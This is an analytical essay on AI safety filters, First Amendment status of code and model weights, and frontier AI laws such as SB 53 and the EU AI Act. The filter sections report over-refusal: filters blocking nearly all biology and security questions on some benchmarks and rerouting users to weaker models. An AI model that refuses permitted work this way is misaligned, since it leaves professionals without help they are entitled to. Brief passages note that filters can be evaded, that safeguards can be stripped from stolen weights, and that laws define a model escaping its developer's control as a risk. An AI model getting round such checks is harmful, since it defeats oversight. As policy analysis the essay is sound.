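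According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test used more than 300 synthetic prompts, which Anthropic generated to avoid using customers' conversations. Anthropic reports that the filter detected 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Those percentages imply that only about a quarter of the prompts, or roughly 80, were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless nuclear conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them almost half the time. This test can't easily rule out even a rate of nearly 4%.

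Anthropic then ran the filter on a share of real traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers were using deliberately worrying prompts, so this is little evidence of how the filter would do against someone trying to look innocent.

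Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that the filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a fair challenge, because blocking an answer protects nobody if the answer gives no real help. But a model trained only on public text might still help someone piece together secrets from public sources, as Morland did. Measuring that help requires an uplift study, because the filter's accuracy doesn't show how much the blocked answers would have helped.

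### Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of Anthropic's first system on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations from its Claude.ai service. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the 2026 successor on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which recorded what the system would have blocked without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the slower filter, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. If the same rates held for the 10 million conversations in the example, the probe would send about 550,000 to the slower filter and the system would block about 5,000.

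The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% makes the new design look more precise than it is, because a last-generation system with separate filters for requests and answers refused only 0.073% of real queries when Cunningham and colleagues measured it. The new design's clearer advantage is that it uses 3.5% as much computing as that older system. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing a large model already needs, and a legislature could more easily require a safeguard that adds 1% than one that adds 24%.

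Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper counts every query the system refused. This makes little difference if hazardous queries are as rare as in the example. More importantly, the figure is an average over all traffic, much of which presumably has nothing to do with dangerous science. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and accounted for nearly all the refusals, the filter would refuse about 5% of them. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that refusals are concentrated in this way. Their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

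### Sending requests to a weaker model

The effect of filtering can be uneven, as with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities. When a filter flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Customers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they have set up this fallback.

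Rerouting makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user usually still gets an answer from a capable model. It also made Anthropic more willing to accept false alarms. At launch, the company rerouted most requests related to biology and chemistry, because improving the filters first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic reported that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

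Independent testers saw much higher refusal rates in some subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis found Opus 4.8 answering in place of Fable on about 8% of its tasks, and on about 35% for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. Another firm, Vals AI, met refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer what Fable refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures.

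These results show that a filter can leave 95% of sessions alone and still make a model nearly useless for a particular profession, but they don't represent a typical customer's experience, because difficult science is much more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use. Results also varied within a field. The security company Endor Labs gave 200 security-related coding tasks to Fable 5 and met no refusals, perhaps because Anthropic means to allow people to use it to write secure code.

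Anthropic has since made the filters more precise. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable went offline in June during a dispute over US export controls and returned with a new security filter. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the filter. In the company's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests rerouted to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

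Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a further change in September, saying that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the security filters. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let the model look for software flaws, though not write programs to exploit them. Penetration testing remained blocked.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that the filters still had a large effect on some kinds of work. In one test, SRE Bench, a weaker model had to help with 195 of 262 tasks, and counting those tasks as failures lowered Fable's score from 22.90% to 10.69%. The same adjustment lowered its score on the firm's broad index of economically useful tasks by only about one percentage point.

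Users may not know what set off a filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including those in biology, to discourage coordinated attacks on the filters. It says false alarms are rarest in the categories where it charges, but researchers still pay when a filter wrongly blocks their requests in those categories.

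Openness about filters may also make them less precise. A statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison says that Anthropic at first hid the filter that Fable applied to work on developing advanced AI models. The company reasoned that a hidden filter could be narrow and rarely wrong, whereas a visible one has to be more robust because users can probe it. It then reversed the decision, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". Users have a good claim to know when a company has replaced the model they chose, but a law requiring companies to tell them might lead companies to block more harmless requests.

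To serve professionals, Anthropic increasingly relies on information about who the user is. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong filters, while organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic is also starting to use "trust signals" from customers' accounts when it filters requests to its Opus models. These measures supply some of the information about purpose that a request lacks, but they add an access rule to the output rule.

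### Knowledge in pieces and filters that come off

Determined testers still get past filters, and Anthropic thinks this is probably impossible to prevent completely. Even a filter that judged every answer correctly would not stop someone from assembling hazardous knowledge out of harmless answers. A large project involves many ordinary questions that a student might ask, and the danger may lie only in combining the answers. The government objected to Morland's article in the *Progressive* case for this reason. A rule against particular hazardous answers would not apply to such questions, and extending it to every piece would block much of what a chemistry course teaches.

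A company can look for patterns across many requests only if it keeps its customers' conversations. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began to store all traffic to its most powerful models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions. By September, Anthropic had exempted eligible business customers until it could offer a system that keeps the records in storage the customer controls. Even complete records would not show what a user had learned from a library or another company's model.

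Filters also depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the public version differs from the restricted one only in the safeguards Anthropic runs around the model. Anyone who obtained those weights could run the model without the filters. Refusal training is harder to remove because it is part of the weights, but someone who has them can weaken it with further training.

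A duty to filter answers does nothing about copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves. To reduce the hazard from those copies, a legislature has to regulate what developers put into a model during training or whether they may publish the weights.

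## Whether code and model weights are speech or working objects

Model weights are stored as computer files, and US courts have disagreed since the 1990s about when publishing such files counts as speech. If publishing weights is speech, the government has to defend a law against it under the First Amendment, but if weights are more like a machine part, the government may need little more than a plausible reason. No appellate court has ruled on weights. The closest precedents concern software for encrypting messages, trading currency and unlocking DVDs, and the newest, Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), concerns files for 3D-printing guns.

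### Encryption and source code

In the early 1990s, US export law classed encryption software with munitions. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and in a computer program. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export either one. In 1996 the Commerce Department took over the rules for nonmilitary encryption. Its rules treated putting a program on the internet where foreigners could reach it as exporting it, but allowed anyone to print the same program in a book without a licence.

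Bernstein sued, and a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion relied on the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write source code, which other trained people can read. A separate program translates it into object code, which a computer can run but people can barely read. Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for colleagues to test it. She therefore held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code as cryptographers use it.

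The government had argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a manual, can control a machine without informing anybody. Fletcher rejected the idea that "even one drop" of function cancels the protection that expression would otherwise have. She noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and argued that this should not give the government unlimited power to restrain speech. People now routinely operate language models in plain English.

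The licensing rules failed constitutional review as a prior restraint on speech. Officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, a standard that gave them almost complete discretion. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a licensing scheme for speech needs a short time limit and prompt court review, and the censor has to go to court and carry the burden of proof. If courts treated model weights as speech, a licensing scheme for releasing them would have to meet the same conditions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think Congress could design a licensing scheme that meets them.

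*Bernstein* has no binding force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his code. People now remember the decision mostly for the slogan "code is speech". Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reads it much more narrowly, as showing only that something can be code and still be speech. Fletcher also expressed no view on object code, because she had no evidence about how people use it to express ideas. Mark and Scher overstate this when they describe it as a refusal to protect object code.

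Peter Junger, a law professor who taught a course on computers and the law, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The trial judge thought source code was too functional for the First Amendment to protect. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit disagreed. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to sheet music, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it as a means of exchanging ideas about programming.

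The Sixth Circuit treated Junger's source code as speech because source code can carry ideas, without asking how readers would use his programs. It considered what the programs do only later, when it chose intermediate scrutiny as the test for the export rules. It sent the case back without deciding whether the rules passed. The court said that national security can outweigh an interest in speech, but that the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural". If a similar standard applied to weights, a state would need evidence of what a model adds to an attacker's abilities.

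### Software that directs action

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, considered a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller advertised it as a system to follow without second-guessing. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the program's signals when customers used it that way, because the signals were meant to produce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". It made no difference that a person placed the trades, since a customer who obeys automatically does what an electronic circuit would do. The court distinguished selling software in this way from publishing it to convey information or opinions.

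A year later the same court decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, in both source and object code. Film studios sued him under a federal law against distributing tools that defeat copy protection. In Krause's account, the court considered whom the code addresses. A programmer's commands to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense. Whether a program's communication to an ordinary user is speech depends on whether it engages the user's mind. Code that one programmer shares with another is presumptively speech, whether it is source or object code.

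Corley therefore had a First Amendment claim, but he lost. The law applied to his program because of its "capacity to instruct a computer" to decrypt a DVD, and the court held that this capacity was not speech. The court thought that the momentary human act needed to run the program did not turn its function into expression. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

### *Defense Distributed*

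Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for 3D printers. One set of files is for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that has no serial number, so police cannot trace it. Others are for AR-15 rifle parts. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue, arguing that publishing the files violated state law on nuisance and negligence. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on memory cards and USB drives instead.

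New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute certain digital files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The ban covers "computer-aided design files", and other code or instructions in the form of a digital model, if they "may be used" to make a 3D printer produce a gun or a gun part. Distribution includes publishing, sharing or offering a file, even for free. The statute thus restricts files based on what they can do and who receives them, and its definition of the offence does not mention the distributor's purpose.

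Defense Distributed used the label "digital firearms information" for many kinds of file. Computer-aided design (CAD) files let people build and alter digital models. According to the company's complaint, CAD files are not ready to print, whereas computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files are. The company also distributed files about gun components in half a dozen specialised formats, and ordinary text documents about assembly methods and federal gun laws. It did not specify in its complaint which of the specialised formats were CAD or CAM files.

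The Third Circuit, whose territory includes New Jersey, ruled against the company on February 12, 2026. Krause's opinion separates two questions that courts often merge, whether the First Amendment covers an activity at all and whether it protects that activity against a particular law. She agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code. But because all code is functional, a court cannot assume that it does. Whoever claims coverage must show that the particular use the law burdens involves communicating ideas. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" is outside the First Amendment.

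This required Krause to reject the comparison with sheet music in *Junger*. She reasoned that music is expressive whenever anyone writes or plays it, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's reply that robbing a bank is an effective way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a constitutional right to teach it that way. A rule that all code is speech would also cast doubt on laws against distributing viruses and ransomware.

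The company also argued that its files were protected simply as information. Its lawyer Josh Blackman had made this argument in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020), relying on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court remarked that creating and sharing information is speech. Krause answered that the Court decided *Sorrell* on a different ground, that the state had tried to suppress marketing messages it disliked. She thought the cases on navigational charts were closer to the question about code, and cited the Ninth Circuit's comparison of an aeronautical chart to a compass in *Winter*, the mushroom case. That comparison is a weak basis for a constitutional rule, because *Winter* was about product liability and mentioned charts only to distinguish them from books.

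Krause listed five things for courts to examine: the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what (if anything) the code communicates. The company's complaint lacked the facts needed to apply them. The company did not identify which files the statute restricted, even though the files included a text document about federal gun law, which plainly could not program a printer. It also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, without explaining what any file conveyed. The trial judge had told the company what facts he needed and offered it a chance to add them. The company declined, so the Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal with prejudice.

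In the ruling, Krause did not decide whether CAD and CAM files are speech, and observed that they may not fit the distinction between source and object code. Because the company had not established First Amendment coverage, the panel also did not consider whether the statute is content-neutral, a prior restraint, or overbroad, or which level of scrutiny it would face. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the decision had improved technology companies' chances because another appeals court had agreed that code can be protected.

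Krause rejected a claim that the statute was vague. The company had argued that a file that "may be used" by one programmer is useless to another. She replied that the statute depends on what the file can do, not on anyone's skill, and that this is a question of fact even when the answer is hard to find. Her reasoning is somewhat encouraging for legislators drafting capability rules, but their task is harder because what a model can do varies with the tools attached to it and its users' skill.

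### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on April 10, 2026. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) asked the Supreme Court on August 10 to hear it. New Jersey first chose not to respond, according to the docket for No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (Supreme Court, 2026). The Court requested a response on September 24, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. As of early December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case. The request suggests that at least one justice was interested, but the Court turns down most petitions even after requesting a response.

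The petition raises one question about code and the First Amendment, and another about whether courts in Texas or New Jersey should have heard the lawsuit. The Fifth and Third Circuits disagreed on the second question, which has long been in dispute. The justices could take the case to settle it without deciding the First Amendment question.

Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considers the function of code at the wrong stage. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that source code is speech and then considers its function when deciding how far the government may regulate it. Under Krause's approach, function is a reason to doubt that the First Amendment applies at all. The order matters because it determines who has to produce evidence. Once a court finds that the First Amendment covers the code, the government must justify its law. Until then, the challenger has to explain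 the technology, perhaps in expert detail and without any prior exchange of evidence. Blackman and Flores add that the Supreme Court treats threats and incitement as speech despite their practical effects, and asks under what conditions the government may punish them.

The Third Circuit's decision does conflict with *Junger*, but the petition's wider claim that it broke with a consensus among appeals courts is less convincing. *Corley* itself placed some uses of code outside the First Amendment, and in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), which the petition also cites, the government had conceded that the First Amendment covered the code. Blackman and Flores call the case ideal because no facts are in dispute, but the justices might prefer to set a rule for code in a case where the record shows what the code is.

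Two weeks after Krause's opinion, a federal trial judge in Florida called her test "persuasive" in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and refused temporary relief to publishers of gun files because their complaint also lacked the necessary facts. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) continues that suit against San Francisco's city attorney and California's attorney general. Future challengers now know what to plead, so later cases are more likely to reach the questions that *Defense Distributed* left open.

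### Applying the test to weights

The programs that train and run a model resemble Bernstein's code, in that people write them and other engineers read them. The weights are different, because an algorithm sets them. Rozenshtein compares the source code for a toy model, which anyone with basic Python can follow, with the same model's weights, a list of numbers that even an expert can't interpret. A real model has billions of weights, and nobody can learn what they do without running the model or analysing it with elaborate software. Rozenshtein concludes that weights are instructions to a machine, much like object code.

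Lawfare's article defending SB 1047, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, also cites the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct. The test requires that someone meant to convey a particular message and that the audience was likely to understand it. Publishing a file of weights will rarely meet either condition. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also class sharing weights as conduct. They accept that users may have a right to hear a model's answers but distinguish those answers from the components that produce them. They note that security researchers treat weights as valuable operational assets that someone might steal or misuse.

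However, readability can't be the whole test. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) observes that nobody can read the etchings on a CD either, yet the music on it is still speech. Weights may also become more readable as researchers get better at interpreting them, and it would be odd if that turned an unchanged file into speech. Krause's questions about use and purpose seem a better guide.

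Paradis argues that weights are data, not instructions. They represent an enormous body of human writing, and the developers who selected that writing exercised editorial judgment. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. Paradis therefore concludes that weights deserve strict scrutiny and the algorithms that use them only intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher take nearly the opposite view. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, which people write and discuss, but probably not the weights.

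The comparison with a CD is imperfect because a CD player reproduces the recording on the disc, whereas a model generates text that may appear nowhere in its training data. Paradis accepts this difference but sees no reason in existing doctrine why it should matter. The example of the two news channels shows that a government could attack a viewpoint by regulating weights. That would be a good reason for strict scrutiny of a law that favoured one kind of training data, but a weaker reason if the law applied equally to both models.

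A different argument for coverage is that researchers communicate by publishing weights. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a public comment, which Rozenshtein quotes, warning the Commerce Department that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". This argument is closest to Fletcher's reasoning, because it depends on how a community of specialists uses the file. A researcher who claims to have found a new way of training models can release the weights as proof, and others can then test the claim and examine how the model works.

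Critics can answer with Kerr's point that any object is informative about itself. Handing over a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. *Encryption Source Code* (2000) describes the lawyer Lee Tien as presuming coverage for every act in which a speaker tries to make a hearer understand something through the conventional meaning of what is said. This generous standard suits source code well, but a model weight of 0.0137 has no conventional meaning.

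The five considerations in Krause's opinion therefore point in different directions.

| Consideration | Against coverage | For coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Numbers for a machine, like object code | Data learned from human writing |
| Use | People download the file and run it | Researchers examine, compare and alter it |
| Who communicates with whom | A person with a computer | One researcher with another |
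| Purpose | To produce a working system | To share or prove a result |
| What it communicates | Nothing that a reader could take from the numbers | A view of the world that reflects the choice of training data |

Whether model weights count as speech probably depends on who releases them and why. A university group that publishes a small model alongside a paper could cite specific facts on every point to argue that its weights are speech. A company that releases a large model mainly so that customers can build products with it would have a harder time making that case. This result follows from a test that examines each use, but it would be awkward for a legislature, because the same file could be speech in one release and a product in another, even though anyone who downloads it can do the same things with it.

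First Amendment coverage might also help a developer less than it hopes. Corley had that coverage and still lost. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, who wants courts to protect frontier AI, complained in mid-2026 that its defenders needed to move beyond "'code is speech' copium". Ball is looking for cases that show that creating, distributing and using such models is expression.

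Use may be the most promising of the three. Rozenshtein concedes that a ban on a file can violate someone's rights even if the file itself falls outside the First Amendment. The government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because the object code that runs it is not speech. EFF makes a similar argument about AI models, writing that freedom of expression "requires access to these tools". It was objecting to a federal order of June 12, 2026, lifted within three weeks, that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

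Rozenshtein replies that most people use models through a company's servers, so restricting weights takes little away from them. This is fair for most chatbot users, but not for someone who needs to keep data private or alter the model. The argument would not have helped the government in June, because Anthropic's customers had never held the weights and still lost access when the company responded to the order by shutting both models down for everyone.

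### When the dangerous function is to inform

A law can restrict an object for what it does even if some people use the object to express themselves. Lawfare's article gives the example of a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is valid even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. Suppose a state forbids publishing the weights of a model that can break into hospital networks without human help. The state is concerned with what happens when a computer runs the file, whether or not anyone reads the model's output. The law resembles the one in *Corley*. Even if a court found some expression in the weights, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. A ban on *answers* about hacking would instead restrict text because of its subject, which would invite strict scrutiny.

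Now suppose the state forbids publishing weights that can teach a novice to make a biological weapon. The wording is almost the same, but these weights injure nobody until a person reads an explanation, understands it and acts on it. Mark and Scher acknowledge the objection that language models are functional "but their function is expressive". The Supreme Court has declined to rely on such labels before. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a case about a ban on hostile signs near embassies, it held that a law is not content-neutral if it is justified by the effect of speech on its audience. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the government described its ban on helping terrorist groups as a regulation of conduct, but the Court replied that the plaintiffs' intended conduct consisted of communicating a message.

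Even Lawfare's article considers a ban on criticism of the government invalid, but a legislature could write that ban as a capability rule too, by forbidding the release of any weights able to produce persuasive criticism of the governor. Hardly anyone would call this a neutral rule about technology. It differs from the rule on biological weapons in what information it tries to suppress and how much harm that information can do. Those are good reasons to treat the two laws differently, but they concern content, and a court would have to weigh them openly.

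For this kind of danger, a capability rule therefore raises the dispute over outputs again. If Salib is right that a model's answers are nobody's protected speech, a law can treat the ability to produce them like any other function. But a ban on the weights also burdens users' rights if Volokh is right that they are entitled to receive the answers. Paradis thinks an output rule would be easier to defend than a capability rule. Courts have let governments punish people for giving instructions for making drugs or committing murder, so there is precedent for a law against a model generating such instructions. A law on the size or release of models, by contrast, restricts all the speech that went into them.

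*Vartuli* may help the government argue that a model's directions are not protected speech. A novice who follows them one at a time without understanding why behaves rather like the customer who placed trades on a program's signals. But the court relied on how the seller had marketed that program, and few AI companies tell customers to follow a model's output without using their own judgment. The argument could also justify restricting recipes and repair manuals, which people follow just as closely and which Fletcher assumed were expression.

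The functional argument is stronger when a machine can use the model's answer directly. If a model produces working malware, or a design file that goes straight into a piece of equipment, the user may not have to understand anything. Such outputs are close to the gun files that New Jersey restricted. The same is true when a model carries out a task itself instead of explaining it. As models carry out more tasks, the functional argument will cover more of the harms that governments fear, because more of those harms will come from what a computer does.

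Model weights would still differ from the code in older cases such as Corley, where the program unlocked DVDs and had little other use. A model that can break into a network can also translate, teach and repair software, and a ban on its weights denies these uses to people who need their own copy. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a court would ask whether the state had burdened much more speech than it needed to. The law would be easier to defend if it let developers publish the weights after removing the dangerous ability, as SB 1047 would have done.

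## Laws triggered by a model's size or capability

California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of any very large AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, even if the model had never given anyone a dangerous answer. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then mostly require developers to plan for such dangers and report them, and let developers decide whether to release a model.

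Laws triggered by a model's size or capability have four parts. A trigger determines which models and companies the law covers, and a definition of catastrophic harm determines which dangers it addresses. The law also imposes duties on covered companies and sets a penalty for neglecting them.

### Training compute as a trigger

The most common trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois set the trigger at more than 10²⁶ operations, or 100 trillion trillion. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days.

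A company can calculate how much compute it will use before it starts training a model, and an outsider with the data centre's records can check the figure. Under California's current law, SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, taking into account how early a company can tell that the law covers it and whether anyone else can verify this. A trigger based on a model's tested ability would be closer to the danger. But a company would learn whether the law applied only after building the model, and experts dispute how much such tests can establish.

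Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a small model trained on specialised biology might help a poisoner more than a large general one would. Governor Gavin Newsom similarly objected, when he vetoed SB 1047, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The threshold can also cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in mid-2026, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Unless it is raised, the threshold will then cover many models that are well behind the best.

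Legislators often add a financial threshold to exempt universities and start-ups. This limits the cost of the law, but a company's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its model is.

### The release ban in SB 1047

The version of SB 1047 that Lawfare's article defended let a developer certify that a model lacked certain hazardous capabilities. It also covered any model as capable as those above the compute threshold, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), contained neither provision. It covered models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold.

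The bill defined "critical harm" as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little supervision in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other harms of comparable severity

The clause on cyberattacks applied to a model that carries out an attack and also to one that gives "precise instructions" for it.

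Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft, prepare a way to shut it down and adopt a written safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer would have been barred from releasing the model or using it commercially. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

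The protocol also had to explain how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, including the removal of its safeguards. This requirement would have been a serious problem for open-weight developers, who can't filter the outputs of downloaded copies.

For a violation that caused injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order.

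"Reasonable care" is a flexible standard. A court would have considered, among other things, whether the developer's protocol was better or worse than those of companies with similar models. This comparison would have given some protection to a careful developer, but also to a careless one if the rest of the industry was just as careless.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first law on the safety of "frontier" AI, the industry's term for the most advanced models.

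The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

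SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 on hacking. If a model explained to a human attacker exactly how to shut down a power grid, SB 1047 would have covered the resulting disaster, but SB 53 probably does not, because a human is supervising the attack. SB 53's weapons clause is its only clause that plainly covers harm from what a model tells someone.

Every developer of a model above the compute threshold must publish a short report with each new release. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and secure unreleased weights. They must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of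 catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

SB 53 does not ban the release of any model. A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, but it largely decides what the framework requires. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company might respond by weakening its framework, but it would have to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

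The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, then agreed on a compromise with the bill's sponsor.

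The replacement text, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's thresholds and definition of harm almost word for word, and drops the ban on release. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so although the requirement resembles a licence, it gives the state no information about whether the model is safe. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

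### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and extra rules for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Crowell & Moring note that the American laws therefore cover fewer models.

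The EU's test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Training compute above a set threshold only creates a presumption that the model has them. A company can argue that its model lacks these capabilities despite the compute, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less. This makes the law harder to evade than one with a fixed compute threshold, but it also makes it harder to predict which models the law will cover.

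The EU AI Act defines harm much more broadly than California's law does. A systemic risk is one specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act sets no minimum number of deaths. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show compliance, names more specific risks, including that a model could make it significantly easier for malicious people to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

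Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025 for new models, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. A company doesn't need approval to put a general-purpose model on the market, but the Commission can require the company to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

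| Law | Trigger | Harm | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage in some cases, or comparable harm | Take reasonable care; withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | In force |
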